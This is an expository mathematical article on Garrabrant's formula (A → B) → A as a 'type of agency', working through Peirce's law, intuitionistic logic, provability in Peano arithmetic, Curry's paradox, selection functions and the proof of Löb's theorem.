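# The formula (A → B) → A and Löb's theorem: proving what an agent will do

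## What (A → B) → A says, and the logic needed to use it

The formula (A → B) → A expresses the idea that an agent takes an action because of what the action leads to. A stands for the action, B for a goal, and the inner arrow for "leads to". Scott Garrabrant, a mathematician who works on the theory of agents, proposed it as "the type of agency" in the post *(A → B) → A* (2018), where the arrows stand for causes or functions. Read as a formula of ordinary logic, it has almost no content. It becomes useful when "A leads to B" is replaced by the stronger statement that there is a proof that A leads to B. The proofs are then partly about the agent that acts on them. The main tool for handling this circularity is Löb's theorem, a 1955 result about what a system of arithmetic can prove about its own proofs.

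### The formula as plain logic

Someone in a stuffy room opens a window because that will cool the room. Let A be "she opens the window" and B be "the room cools". Then A → B is the fact she acts on, and (A → B) → A means that this fact brings about A.

The quickest test is to read both arrows as the arrow of ordinary logic, material implication. On that reading A → B is false in one case only, when A is true and B is false. It is true whenever A is false, whatever B may be. That leaves four cases to go through:

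| A | B | A → B | (A → B) → A |
|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | true | true |
| true | false | false | true |
| false | true | true | false |
| false | false | true | false |

The last column repeats the first, so in classical logic (A → B) → A is equivalent to A. The formula is true if she opens the window and false if she leaves it shut, whatever the room's temperature. It is not a law of logic, because a law must be true on every row.

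The second row looks especially wrong. She opens the window and the room stays hot, yet the formula that was supposed to mean "she opens it because that cools the room" is still true.

The formula (A → B) → A is easy to confuse with Peirce's law, ((A → B) → A) → A, which is a law of logic, unlike the shorter formula. The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce published it in 1885 with a short argument. An implication is false only when its premise is true and its conclusion is false, so for the law to fail, (A → B) → A would have to be true and A false. Then A → B would also have to be false, because otherwise A would follow from it. But A → B is false only when A is true, which contradicts the assumption that A is false.

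Peirce's law therefore lets us conclude A from (A → B) → A, but it doesn't prove (A → B) → A itself. The converse, that A implies (A → B) → A, is trivial because a true statement follows from anything. ProofWiki's *Peirce's Law/Strong Form* states both directions as a single equivalence and notes that it depends on the law of excluded middle, the principle that for every statement X, either X or not-X is true.

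Adding the woman's other knowledge to A → B does not help, as a commenter under Garrabrant's post showed. Call this knowledge K. It includes the facts that she dislikes the heat, that the window is within reach, and so on. If K together with A → B entails A, then K alone entails A. Suppose K holds. If A → B is true, A follows. If A → B is false, A is still true, because a material implication is false only when its antecedent is true and its consequent is false. The fact about the window cooling the room is therefore not needed to derive A.

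Suppose K is the policy "if opening the window cools the room, she opens it". With material implication, following this policy means opening the window even when the air outside is hotter than the air inside, although in ordinary English the policy would let her keep it shut. If she kept it shut, A would be false, so A → B would be true, and the policy would require her to open it. Material implication can't express the fact that opening the window *would have* warmed the room. When the window stays shut, "if she opens it, the room cools" and "if she opens it, the room warms" are both true.

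### Without the law of excluded middle

The argument about K splits into cases, so it relies on excluded middle. The same commenter then asked what happens in intuitionistic logic, the standard system without that principle. There, a proof of "X or Y" has to be a proof of one of the two, and a proof of X → Y is a method for turning any proof of X into a proof of Y. Peirce's law is not a theorem of intuitionistic logic. According to Metamath Proof Explorer's *peirce* (1992), an entry in a library of computer-checked proofs, adding the law to the implication-only part of intuitionistic logic gives the implication-only part of classical logic.

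A second computer-checked proof, by Makarius, in *Theory Peirce*, makes the classical step easy to find. The proof assumes (A → B) → A and not-A, aiming for a contradiction. Not-A gives A → B, because anything follows from the contradiction between A and not-A. The formula then gives A, which contradicts not-A. An intuitionist accepts all of this, but only as a proof of not-not-A, meaning that A cannot be refuted. Concluding A itself requires classical logic. So without excluded middle, the formula follows from A and implies not-not-A.

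A follows from K and A → B exactly when (A → B) → A follows from K. The formula is therefore the weakest knowledge that suffices, and since it may be weaker than A, K no longer has to entail A.

To be sure that it really is weaker, one needs a case where (A → B) → A has an intuitionistic proof and A has none. The commenter supplied one. Take two arbitrary statements P and Q, and let

A = ((P → Q) → P) → P  and  B = P → Q.

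Here A is Peirce's law for P and Q. The proof of (A → B) → A goes as follows.

1. Assume A → B. The aim is to reach A, which is itself an implication, so assume its premise, (P → Q) → P, and aim for P.
2. Because of that premise, P will follow as soon as P → Q does. So assume P for the moment and aim for Q.
3. Since P holds, anything implies P. In particular (P → Q) → P implies P, and that is A.
4. A and A → B give B, which is P → Q.
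5. P → Q and the temporary assumption P give Q. Dropping the assumption leaves P → Q.
6. P → Q and the premise (P → Q) → P give P. Dropping the premise leaves A, and dropping A → B leaves (A → B) → A.

No step in this proof uses excluded middle. Kurt Gödel's truth table with three values, 0, ½ and 1, shows that A has no intuitionistic proof. In this table, X → Y has the value 1 if the value of X is no greater than that of Y, and otherwise has the value of Y. Every theorem of intuitionistic logic then has the value 1, whatever values its letters take. If P has the value ½ and Q has the value 0, then P → Q has the value 0, (P → Q) → P has the value 1, and A has the value ½, so A is not a theorem. B also has the value 0, so A → B has the value 0 and (A → B) → A has the value 1, as the proof above requires.

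In the weaker logic, (A → B) → A does differ from A, but the difference is of little use in describing an agent. A is still true classically in the example, and the commenter pointed out that this is unavoidable because, by Peirce's law, A is at least a classical theorem whenever (A → B) → A is a theorem. Weakening the logic has not made the woman's choice depend on how the window affects the room.

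Changing the inner arrow is more promising. The woman opens the window because she has worked out that opening it cools the room. The truth of A → B alone does not make her open it, since A → B might be true only because she is about to leave the window shut. If we replace "she has worked out" with "there is a proof", we need a language that can state facts about both agents and proofs, and arithmetic is enough.

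### Programs and proofs as statements about numbers

Peano arithmetic, or PA, is the standard list of axioms for the natural numbers. A few specify how zero, "plus one", addition and multiplication behave. The rest are instances of induction: if 0 has a property, and n + 1 has it whenever n does, then every number has it. There is one such axiom for every property that a formula of the language can express, so the list is infinite, but a computer can check whether a given formula is on it.

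Programs can be described in arithmetic using a coding that Gödel introduced for formulas and proofs, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems* sets out in detail. Each symbol gets a number, and any sequence of numbers can be coded as a single number. Each formula therefore gets a number, and so does each proof, since a proof is a sequence of formulas. The run of a program is a sequence of machine states, so it can be coded in the same way. Whenever a mechanical procedure can decide whether some relation holds between given numbers, there is an arithmetical formula for the relation such that PA proves every true instance and refutes every false one. One such relation is "The number r codes a run of program p that ends with output 1". "Program p outputs 1" can therefore be written in arithmetic as the statement that such an r exists.

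If the agent is a program, A can be a statement about what the program returns. *A counterexample to an informal conjecture on proof length and logical counterfactuals* gives a compact example with two programs. A() is the agent, and U() is the world, which returns a payoff that depends on what A() returns. The agent's only instruction is to return 1 if PA proves that A() = 1 implies U() = 10, and to return 2 otherwise. Here A is the statement "A() = 1" and B is the statement "U() = 10". No actual computer could be sure of reaching the "otherwise", since it would first have to rule out infinitely many candidate proofs. But "no proof exists" is a definite statement about numbers, so the question of what this idealised agent returns has a definite answer.

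Checking a proof is mechanical, so PA also has a formula for "the number p codes a proof of the formula with code x". We write □X for the statement that some number codes a proof of X, meaning that X is provable in PA. The notation ⊢ X also means that PA proves X, but it is a claim about PA made from outside PA, while □X is itself a sentence of arithmetic, which PA may or may not be able to prove.

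Three rules govern the box. Martin Löb stated them in 1955. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic*, they simplify a 1939 set by David Hilbert and Paul Bernays.

1. If ⊢ X, then ⊢ □X.
2. ⊢ □(X → Y) → (□X → □Y).
3. ⊢ □X → □□X.

The first holds because any proof of X is coded by a particular number, and PA can verify by calculation that this number codes a proof of X. The second holds because a proof of X → Y followed by a proof of X needs only one more line to become a proof of Y. The third is that PA can prove the first, which means PA can prove that if there is a proof of X, then there is a proof that there is one.

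The rules are mostly used together. If PA proves X → Y, then it proves □(X → Y) by rule 1, and therefore □X → □Y by rule 2. So we can put a box on both sides of any implication that PA has proved, and almost every argument about provability uses this step.

Rule 1 applies only when PA has already proved X. It does not give ⊢ X → □X, which means that PA proves "if X is true, X is provable". That claim is false for many X.

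### Sentences that refer to themselves

The agent's code in the example above mentions A(), its own output. Programmers will find nothing odd in a program with access to its own source code, but it is harder to see how a sentence of arithmetic could mention itself. Writing the sentence's code number into it would make it a longer sentence with a different code number.

The diagonal lemma answers this. For every formula C(x) with one free variable, there is a sentence D such that

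⊢ D ↔ C(⌜D⌝),

where ⌜D⌝ is the code number of D. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems* gives the construction, which relies on one operation, putting a number into a formula in place of its variable. Let H(x) be the formula "if you take the formula with code x and put the number x itself into it, the code of the result has property C". H(x) is a formula with one free variable, so it has a code, say k. Now put k into H(x), and let D be the result, H(k).

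Written out, D is the statement that putting k into the formula with code k produces a formula whose code has property C. The formula with code k is H(x), and putting k into it produces H(k), which is D. PA can carry out this substitution, so PA proves that D holds exactly when the code of D has property C. D contains k, which is the code of a shorter formula, and a recipe for getting from k to D, but it doesn't contain its own code.

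People often describe such a D as a sentence that "says of itself" that it has property C. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns against taking this too seriously, since the lemma provides only that D and C(⌜D⌝) provably have the same truth value, which is much less than having the same meaning. This equivalence is enough for the logic of agents. For a program that consults proofs about itself, we need only know that PA proves "the program acts" equivalent to some condition about what is provable, where the condition itself mentions the sentence "the program acts".

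### What PA cannot prove about itself

Gödel's second incompleteness theorem can be proved from the lemma and the three rules. Let ⊥ be an obviously false statement such as 0 = 1. PA is consistent exactly when it does not prove ⊥, so ¬□⊥ expresses "PA is consistent" in the language of arithmetic. The theorem is that if PA is consistent, it does not prove ¬□⊥.

The diagonal lemma gives a sentence G with ⊢ G ↔ ¬□G. If PA proved G, it would also prove □G by rule 1 and ¬□G by the equivalence, so it would be inconsistent. Hence PA does not prove G if it is consistent.

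This is half of Gödel's first theorem. The second theorem comes from carrying out the same reasoning inside PA. Boxing both sides of G → ¬□G gives □G → □¬□G, and rule 3 gives □G → □□G. So if G is provable, both □G and its negation are provable, and therefore so is ⊥. PA has now proved □G → □⊥, and hence the contrapositive, ¬□⊥ → ¬□G. If PA also proved ¬□⊥, it would prove ¬□G and therefore G, which a consistent PA does not prove.

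*Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* notes that the implication from consistency to ¬□G is provable in PA but not in Q, a weaker system without induction. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem does not rule out a proof of PA's consistency in some other system. Gerhard Gentzen gave such a proof in 1936, using a form of induction that extends beyond the natural numbers, but an agent that reasons only in PA cannot carry out that proof.

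### Löb's theorem

Absent from the three rules is the step from □X to X. Anyone who trusts PA believes □X → X for every X, because that is just to believe that whatever PA proves is true. PA cannot prove all of these implications, since for X = ⊥ the implication amounts to ¬□⊥, the consistency statement. Löb's theorem settles which of them it can prove:

If ⊢ □X → X, then ⊢ X.

The converse of Löb's theorem also holds, because if PA proves X, it also proves that anything implies X. So PA proves "if X is provable, then X" exactly when it proves X. Gödel's second theorem is the case X = ⊥: if PA proved □⊥ → ⊥, it would prove ⊥.

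Löb was answering a question that the logician Leon Henkin had raised in 1952. Gödel's G is equivalent to its own unprovability, and Henkin asked whether a sentence equivalent to its own *provability* is provable. Georg Kreisel soon pointed out that the answer depends on how one writes "provable" in arithmetic. Löb showed that every such sentence is provable when "provable" is written in the ordinary way. The general theorem came from the anonymous referee of Löb's paper, whom Löb credited and who turned out to be Henkin.

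Henkin's sentence is easier to picture as a program. Suppose a program controls a window and searches through all the proofs of PA for a proof that the program itself opens the window. If it finds one, it opens the window. Otherwise it keeps searching and the window stays shut. Let A be the statement that the program opens the window. Then PA proves A ↔ □A. Half of this equivalence is □A → A, so by Löb's theorem PA proves A. The search therefore finds a proof after finitely many steps, and the window opens. This is hard to see from the code, which seems to allow either outcome, because a shut window would be consistent with there being no proof.

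## Reading the arrows as functions: an agent as a rule from predictions to actions

Garrabrant's post contains no proofs. If the arrows in *(A → B) → A* stand for functions, A and B are sets instead of statements. A contains the actions open to the agent, and B contains the possible outcomes. A function from A to B assigns an outcome to every action, including those the agent won't take, which material implication could not do.

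A function from A to B is a model of what each action leads to. Suppose the woman in the stuffy room can open the window, switch on a fan or do nothing. In one model she might hold, opening the window cools the room and the other two actions leave it hot. A → B is the set of all such models, and (A → B) → A is the set of functions that take a model and return an action. Programmers call such expressions types because they specify a function's input and output. A function k of type (A → B) → A is a choice rule.

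Garrabrant's clearest example is argmax. If the outcomes are real numbers, argmax takes a function from actions to numbers and returns an action with the highest number, so its type is (A → ℝ) → A. It needs a rule for breaking ties, and if the set of actions is infinite, there may be no highest number.

Gradient descent, which lowers a quantity by repeated small steps downhill, fits the formula more loosely, as Garrabrant admitted. For example, f(x) = (x − 3)² has slope −6 at x = 0, so the local model there is that a small change dx in x changes f by about −6 · dx. Gradient descent turns this model into an actual change in x, say +0.6. Garrabrant wrote the type as (∂X → ∂R) → ∂X, from the predicted effects of small changes to one small change. Unlike argmax, gradient descent can't pick the best option in its model, because the local model has none. A longer step always seems to lower f further,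 so the step length has to come from outside the model.

### Eight models, three actions

With three actions and two outcomes, cool and hot, there are 2³ = 8 possible models. Suppose the woman goes through the actions in the order window, fan, nothing, and takes the first one that her model predicts will cool the room. If there is no such action, she does nothing.

| Window | Fan | Nothing | Her choice |
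|---|---|---|---|
| cool | cool | cool | window |
| cool | cool | hot | window |
| cool | hot | cool | window |
| cool | hot | hot | window |
| hot | cool | cool | fan |
| hot | cool | hot | fan |
| hot | hot | cool | nothing |
| hot | hot | hot | nothing |

This is one choice rule among 3⁸ = 6,561, since a rule may assign any of the three actions to each of the eight models. Only 72 of them pick a cooling action whenever the model contains one. (There are three options for the model where all three actions cool the room, two for each of the three models where two do, one for each of the three models where one does, and three for the model where none does, which gives 3 × 2³ × 1³ × 3 = 72.) Another 72 pick a heating action whenever there is one, and three ignore the model and always return the same action. Calling (A → B) → A "the type of agency" is therefore generous, because thousands of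 rules with no recognisable purpose have the same form as a purposeful choice.

Whichever rule she follows, she must choose the same action for at least three models, because there are eight models and only three actions. In general, if B has more than one element, no choice rule can assign a different action to every model, even when A is infinite. Garrabrant derived this result from William Lawvere's fixed-point theorem. For sets, the theorem concerns lists that assign a model F_a to each action a. If every model is on the list, then every function σ from B to B has a fixed point, an outcome that σ leaves unchanged.

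1. Given σ, define a new model g by g(a) = σ(F_a(a)).
2. Every model is on the list, so g is F_c for some action c.
3. Then F_c(c) = g(c) = σ(F_c(c)), so σ leaves the outcome F_c(c) unchanged.

If B has more than one element, some function σ sends every outcome to a different one. For cool and hot, σ swaps the two. No list that assigns one model to each action can then contain every model. If a choice rule never gave two models the same action, we could build a complete list by labeling each action with the model that leads to it and giving any unused action an arbitrary model. So every choice rule gives at least two models the same action.

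In *Substructural fixed-point theorems and the diagonal argument*, Roberts traces the swap to Georg Cantor, who used it on sequences of two symbols to show that some infinite sets are larger than others. Gödel's first incompleteness theorem is another special case. In the expression F_a(a), a model takes its own label as input, which corresponds to putting the number k into the formula with code k.

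Garrabrant concluded that the arrows of agency have to be "lossy" in order to make sense of games. In a two-player game, each player turns a model into an action, and that action determines which model the other player faces. Player 1's action therefore affects player 2's action, which in turn affects player 1's. Garrabrant argued that this cycle makes sense only if the choice rules lose enough information to avoid a contradiction.

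A commenter objected that Lawvere's theorem is too weak to be useful here, because it implies only that two different models can lead to the same action, as when two functions have the same argmax. Matching pennies seems to support the objection. In this game, two players each show heads or tails, and the first wins if the coins match and the second if they differ. Each player has two actions and four possible models, so each choice rule must assign the same action to some different models, as the theorem guarantees. This does not prevent a contradiction when both players maximise, because the first copies the second while the second does the opposite of the first, and no pair of actions satisfies both.

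### What a choice rule has to be built on

No single rule can work for every A and B. Such a rule would follow from a proof of (A → B) → A in intuitionistic logic, but the formula can't be proved there. A commenter on Garrabrant's post gave a direct argument. If A and B are both empty, there is exactly one function from A to B, so the rule would receive that function as its model and have to return an action from an empty set. The commenter also noticed that Hoogle, a search engine for functions in the programming language Haskell, listed nothing with this type.

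The same commenter at first thought that a rule must have access to an element of A or of B, depending on which of the two it is tailored to. Another reader corrected the part about B. If there are actions but no outcomes, there are no models either, so a rule exists trivially because it has no inputs to handle. The set A must still have an element. But someone who knows one action, and nothing else about A or B, can write only the rule that takes that action whatever the model.

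More information about A alone does not help much. A rule that works the same way for every B must return the same action after we relabel the outcomes. If we give all the outcomes the same label, every model becomes identical, so the rule must return the same action for every model. The choice can depend on the predictions only if the rule uses something about the outcomes, usually an ordering from worse to better, together with some way of searching through the actions.

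A rule that does all this can still fail if the model is wrong. Let f be the woman's model and t the true one, and suppose the air outside is hotter than the air inside. She expects that only opening the window will cool the room, so k(f) is "window". She expects the outcome f(k(f)), a cool room, but gets t(k(f)), a hot one. If the fan would have cooled the room, then k(t) is "fan", and the same rule would have worked with a better model. In the comments, readers proposed measuring how far apart f(k(f)) and t(k(f)) are, which requires a notion of distance between outcomes.

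### Choosing in sequence

*Sequential Games and Optimal Strategies*, by Escardó and Oliva, studied functions of this type before Garrabrant wrote, and called them selection functions. It calls functions of type (A → B) → B quantifiers. Every selection function k gives a quantifier that takes a model f to f(k(f)), the outcome expected from the chosen action. The name "quantifier" comes from logic. If the outcomes are "true" and "false", then "f is true for some action" is a quantifier, and a selection function for it returns an action that makes f true whenever there is one. Some quantifiers have no selection function. For example, the quantifier that gives the outcome 0 for every model has none, because in a model where every action leads to 1, no action leads to 0.

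Their examples also show that an interesting choice rule doesn't have to order the outcomes, which was a question in the comments on Garrabrant's post. If actions and outcomes form the same set, and every function f under consideration has a fixed point, then an operator that takes f and returns an x with f(x) = x is a selection function. A pollster would need such an operator to find a turnout forecast that stays correct after it is published.

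Two selection functions can be combined into one. In Escardó and Oliva's example, a driver chooses a petrol station and the owner of the stations then chooses which fuel to sell her. She wants the lowest price and the owner wants the highest. Suppose the prices per litre are these:

| | Fuel P | Fuel Q |
|---|---|---|
| Station 1 | 1.50 | 1.80 |
| Station 2 | 1.70 | 1.60 |

Let ε be the driver's rule, which minimises, and δ the owner's rule, which maximises. Let q(x, y) be the price of fuel y at station x. The product ε ⊗ δ works backwards from the second choice.

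1. For each station x, apply δ to the prices at that station. The result, y_x, is the fuel the owner would pick there: Q at station 1, for 1.80, and P at station 2, for 1.70.
2. Apply ε to the function that takes each station x to q(x, y_x). The driver compares 1.80 with 1.70 and picks station 2.
3. Return the pair of choices, which is station 2 and fuel P.

She avoids station 1 even though it has the cheapest fuel. If she could also choose the fuel, δ would minimise too, and the same construction would return station 1 and fuel P at 1.50.

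The product takes a function on pairs of moves and returns a pair of moves, so it is also a selection function. One can therefore combine it with a third rule for a third move, and so on. Game theorists call this method backward induction. Escardó and Oliva proved that the product computes optimal strategies for any number of rounds if the quantifier for each round has a selection function. They extended the result to games with no fixed length, as long as finitely many moves determine the outcome of every play.

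Such searches can be shortened because many models lead to the same choice. Suppose the driver looks at station 2 first and finds that she would pay 1.70 there. As soon as she sees a price of 1.80 at station 1, she can stop looking, because no other price at that station could make her choose it. Game-playing programs use this shortcut, which is called alpha-beta pruning. In *Alpha-Beta Pruning via Monadic Continuations*, Escardó and Oliva (2026) built it into their quantifiers by passing along the best results that each player can already count on. They proved that the pruned search finds the same optimal outcomes and plays as an exhaustive one, and checked the proof by computer. On a small game with 36 possible plays, their program evaluated 18, and for Tic-Tac-Toe the number of plays it evaluated fell by a factor of 39.

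The rules in a program need not be optimal. *Handling the Selection Monad (Full Version)* (Plotkin and Xie, 2025) describes a programming language in which programmers write their own rules for making choices. When a program reaches a choice, the system gives the rule a function that maps each option to the loss the program would then incur, and the rule uses this function to pick an option. One of the paper's rules is argmax. Given the candidate passwords "aaa", "aabb" and "abc", and a score equal to the length plus the square of the number of different characters, it picks "abc", which scores 12, while "aaa" scores 4 and "aabb" scores 8.

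Another of their rules is gradient descent, which they use to fit a straight line to data. It computes the gradient of the loss at the line's current parameters and returns new parameters, moved downhill by 0.01 times the gradient. With the current parameters and step size fixed, this is a function from loss functions to parameters, so it has the type (X → ℝ) → X. Garrabrant's loosest example therefore fits the original type without infinitesimals.

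### The causal reading

If the arrows stand for causes instead of functions, (A → B) → A is hard to draw as an ordinary causal diagram. Arrows in those diagrams run from one variable to another, but the second arrow in this formula starts from the first arrow. Garrabrant suggested a way to extend the diagrams but was not sure that it worked.

John Wentworth, another researcher on the theory of agents, proposed a simpler version in 2020. It makes the causal model M, which describes how B depends on A, an explicit input to A. This creates no loop in time, because A depends on the model of B and not on B itself, which comes later.

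Wentworth's example is an investor who can put in anything from nothing to one dollar. Suppose the payout is twice the investment, so the investor puts in the whole dollar. This alone doesn't show whether the investor is an agent or a mechanism that always puts in a dollar. If someone intervenes and fixes the payout at two dollars regardless of the investment, the mechanism still puts in a dollar, but the agent, whose choice depends on M, puts in nothing. This test assumes that the agent learns of the change. When a reader asked why the notation did not separate the true model from the agent's beliefs, Wentworth replied that they are the same for an idealised agent, which in the earlier notation means f = t.

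In *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) use a similar idea to define an agent. Each variable in their causal models has a mechanism that determines its value. A mechanism is an agent with a given utility function if it responds rationally to every possible setting of the other mechanisms, in the main case by maximising expected utility. They call the agent non-trivial if its behaviour differs between at least two of those settings. This rules out the mechanism that always invests a dollar but still allows erratic mechanisms, because any response is rational for an agent whose utility is constant. Similarly, most of the 6,561 rules for the stuffy room respond to the model without pursuing anything.

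Jørgensen and colleagues' main example is a learning system with two parts. An "actor" chooses the action with the highest predicted reward, f, and a "critic" adjusts f to bring it closer to the actual reward, t. Neither part maximises the actual reward, but they showed that the pair can validly be described, at a higher level, as a single agent that does.

A single agent with a choice rule k receives a model f that assigns an outcome to each action before the agent applies k. Nothing in f depends on what k returns, so there is no self-reference. The situation would be different if the agent had to derive f by reasoning about a world that contains its own program, because the action that program returns is one of the facts about that world.

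## From the bare formula to Löb's theorem

To reason about such an agent, we first have to state when it acts. The obvious attempt is "the agent acts if and only if acting leads to the goal", or A ↔ (A → B). This adds the converse, A → (A → B), to the formula (A → B) → A.

| A | B | A → B | A ↔ (A → B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | true | true |
| true | false | false | false |
| false | true | true | false |
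| false | false | true | false |

Only the first row makes the specification true, so A ↔ (A → B) is equivalent to "A and B". The woman in the stuffy room was supposed to open the window if that cools the room and otherwise leave it shut. With material implication, the specification instead means that she opens the window and the room cools. If the room will stay hot whatever she does, she cannot satisfy the specification, even by leaving the window shut.

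### Curry's paradox

An instruction that nobody can follow does no harm to logic. The trouble begins if we define A by A ↔ (A → B), much as a program's code defines what the program does, because we may then use the equivalence in proofs. It proves B, whatever B is:

1. Assume A.
2. By the equivalence, A → B.
3. A and A → B give B.
4. Dropping the assumption leaves A → B.
5. By the equivalence again, A.
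6. A → B and A give B.

The same six steps prove that the room cools and that 0 = 1. The American logician Haskell Curry published the first modern paradox of this kind in 1942, in terms of properties. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Curry's Paradox* (2017) gives the example of a friend who tells you that if the very sentence she is uttering is true, then time is infinite. By the argument above, her saying this is enough to prove that time is infinite.

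Her sentence involves truth but not properties. Peter Geach and Martin Löb published the first versions of this kind, both in 1955. Löb's is a remark at the end of *Solution of a Problem of Leon Henkin*, the paper that proves his theorem, and he credited it to the paper's referee. He also pointed out that the derivation never uses the word "not". The liar paradox, about a sentence equivalent to its own untruth, does need negation, so some logics with unusual rules for "not" avoid the liar paradox but not Curry's.

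The argument uses the assumption A twice, once to obtain A → B and once to derive B from it. This relies on contraction, the rule that leads from A → (A → B) to A → B. Some logicians block the paradox by giving up contraction, and a few by giving up modus ponens, the step from X and X → Y to Y. PA uses classical logic, which has both, so if PA is consistent, it cannot contain the sentence that produces the paradox.

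### Truth has no formula in arithmetic

It is not obvious why the sentence should be missing, since the diagonal lemma supplies self-referential sentences for every formula C(x). But C(x) has to be a formula about a number x. To get Curry's sentence from the lemma, we would need C(x) to be "if the sentence with code x is true, then B", and for that we would need a formula True(x) such that PA proves

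True(⌜X⌝) ↔ X

for every sentence X. With such a formula, the lemma would give a sentence A equivalent to True(⌜A⌝) → B, and therefore to A → B. Taking 0 = 1 for B, PA would prove 0 = 1. So if PA is consistent, it has no such formula.

This is a version of Alfred Tarski's theorem that truth in arithmetic is not definable in arithmetic. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Gödel first arrived at his incompleteness results by noticing the same fact. Tarski's remedy was a hierarchy of languages, each with a truth predicate for the sentences of the language below. This hierarchy doesn't help an agent that reasons about itself, because its truth predicates never apply to sentences that contain them.

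PA proves the naive specification, A ↔ (A → B), only when the goal B is already a theorem and so certain to be reached anyway. In that case, any theorem, such as 0 = 0, can serve as A. Otherwise, Curry's argument shows that no sentence can.

### The proof of Löb's theorem

Arithmetic does have a formula for provability, so we can apply the diagonal lemma to "if the sentence with code x is provable, then X". For any X, this gives a sentence Ψ with ⊢ Ψ ↔ (□Ψ → X). Löb's proof applies Curry's argument to Ψ, using the three earlier rules for □: if X is a theorem, so is □X (rule 1), □ distributes over implication (rule 2), and □X implies □□X (rule 3).

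Suppose that ⊢ □X → X. The aim is to show ⊢ X.

| Line | PA proves | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ψ ↔ (□Ψ → X) | diagonal lemma |
| 2 | Ψ → (□Ψ → X) | half of line 1 |
| 3 | □Ψ → □(□Ψ → X) | rules 1 and 2, applied to line 2 |
| 4 | □(□Ψ → X) → (□□Ψ → □X) | rule 2 |
| 5 | □Ψ → (□□Ψ → □X) | lines 3 and 4 |
| 6 | □Ψ → □□Ψ | rule 3 |
| 7 | □Ψ → □X | lines 5 and 6 |
| 8 | □Ψ → X | line 7 and the supposition □X → X |
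| 9 | Ψ | line 8 and the other half of line 1 |
| 10 | □Ψ | rule 1, applied to line 9 |
| 11 | X | lines 8 and 10 |

Lines 2 to 7 are easier to understand from outside PA. If PA proved Ψ, it would also prove □Ψ by rule 1, and Ψ and □Ψ together give X. So a proof of Ψ can always be extended to a proof of X. Line 7 is the same claim, proved within PA.

Lines 1 to 7 do not use the supposition, so they hold for every X. The converse of line 7 also holds, because X implies Ψ and we can box both sides. PA therefore proves that □Ψ and □X are equivalent. Replacing □Ψ with □X in line 1 shows that the self-referential sentence Ψ is equivalent to the theorem's hypothesis, □X → X, which does not refer to itself.

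PA must prove □X → X, and not only because the formula is true, since line 10 applies rule 1 to line 9, and rule 1 works only on what PA has proved. For example, if X is ⊥, then Ψ is Gödel's sentence, which is equivalent to its own unprovability. If PA is consistent, □⊥ → ⊥ and lines 8 and 9 are true, but PA does not prove them, so line 10 is false.

Graham Priest, a philosopher of logic, compared this proof with Curry's argument in the review Inference (2021). Here they are step by step, with X as the conclusion of both:

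| Step | Curry, from A ↔ (A → X) | Löb, from Ψ ↔ (□Ψ → X) |
|---|---|---|
| Assume | A | □Ψ |
| Apply the equivalence | A → X | □(□Ψ → X), by rules 1 and 2 |
| Use the assumption again | A | □□Ψ, by rule 3 |
| Combine | X | □X, by rule 2 |
| Remove the box | (nothing to do) | X, by the supposition □X → X |
| Drop the assumption | A → X | □Ψ → X |
| Apply the equivalence backwards | A | Ψ |
| Add a box | (nothing to do) | □Ψ, by rule 1 |
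| Combine | X | X |

Both arguments use their assumption twice, so both rely on contraction. The important difference is in the row "Remove the box". Curry's argument reaches X where Löb's has only reached □X, and PA has no general rule for getting from □X to X. If PA proves □X → X, the rest of Curry's argument goes through and X is a theorem. If it doesn't, the argument stops there and proves only line 7, instead of proving every sentence.

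### How the theorem differs from the formula

Löb's theorem looks much like Garrabrant's formula. If we put □A for the inner A and A for B, then (A → B) → A becomes (□A → A) → A. PA does not prove this formula in general, and it is different from Löb's theorem, though the two are easy to confuse.

The formula (□A → A) → A is true if A is true, and also if □A → A is false, which happens when □A is true and A is false. So it is equivalent to "A or □A". For A = ⊥, the formula is equivalent to the statement that PA proves a contradiction. PA does not prove this statement, assuming that everything it proves is true.

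On the same assumption, □A never holds without A, so "A or □A" is true exactly when A is. The original formula was also equivalent to A, so adding the box doesn't change when the formula is true, only whether PA can prove it. For example, let A be ¬□⊥, the statement that PA is consistent. If A is false, PA is inconsistent and proves everything, including A. PA can formalize this argument, so it proves "A or □A", although by Gödel's second theorem it does not prove A.

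Löb's theorem, on the other hand, is about what PA proves. The three statements that are easy to mix up are these:

| Statement | Status |
|---|---|
| (□A → A) → A | equivalent to "A or □A", not a theorem in general |
| If ⊢ □A → A, then ⊢ A | Löb's theorem |
| □(□A → A) → □A | a theorem of PA for every A |

The last of these is the internal form of Löb's theorem, the version that PA itself can state and prove. We could obtain it by repeating the whole proof inside PA, but Halbach and Visser, in *The Henkin Sentence* (2014), give a shorter derivation that applies Löb's theorem to its own internal form. Let L be the sentence □(□A → A) → □A.

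1. Assume □L and □(□A → A). The aim is □A.
2. Rule 3 gives □□(□A → A).
3. This and □L give □□A, by rule 2.
4. □□A and □(□A → A) give □A, by rule 2.
5. Dropping the assumptions leaves □L → L, which PA has now proved.
6. By Löb's theorem, PA proves L.

The internal form also implies the theorem. If ⊢ □A → A, then ⊢ □(□A → A) by rule 1, so ⊢ □A by the internal form, and ⊢ A follows from □A → A. Dick de Jongh, a Dutch logician, found that rule 3 follows from the internal form and the other two rules. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces the first statement of the internal form as a principle of modal logic to a 1963 paper by Timothy Smiley on the logical basis of ethics, which did not deal with arithmetic.

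A proof of (□A → A) → A is missing one step. Assume □A → A. If we could infer □(□A → A) from this, the internal form would give □A, and the assumption would then give A. But that inference requires X → □X, which PA does not prove for every X.

In some systems, a formula with the shape of (A → B) → A is a law. nLab's *Löb's theorem* describes one from the study of recursive programs, where the modality ▸, pronounced "later", replaces □. A statement that holds now also holds later, so P → ▸P holds for every P, and (▸P → P) → P is an axiom for every P. Together these give (▸P → P) → ▸P, which has that shape with ▸P as A and P as B.

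Substituting A for B also removed the goal. In (□A → A) → A, the agent's action depends only on whether a proof that it acts would lead it to act, not on the temperature of the room. A useful specification needs both the box and the goal, and the box can go in more than one place. Putting it around the whole premise gives □(□A → A) → A, the hypothesis of a variant of Löb's theorem called Payor's lemma.

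### Sentences equivalent to their own provability

The statement that the window-opening program opens its window is a Henkin sentence, a sentence H with ⊢ H ↔ □H. By Löb's theorem, every such sentence is provable.

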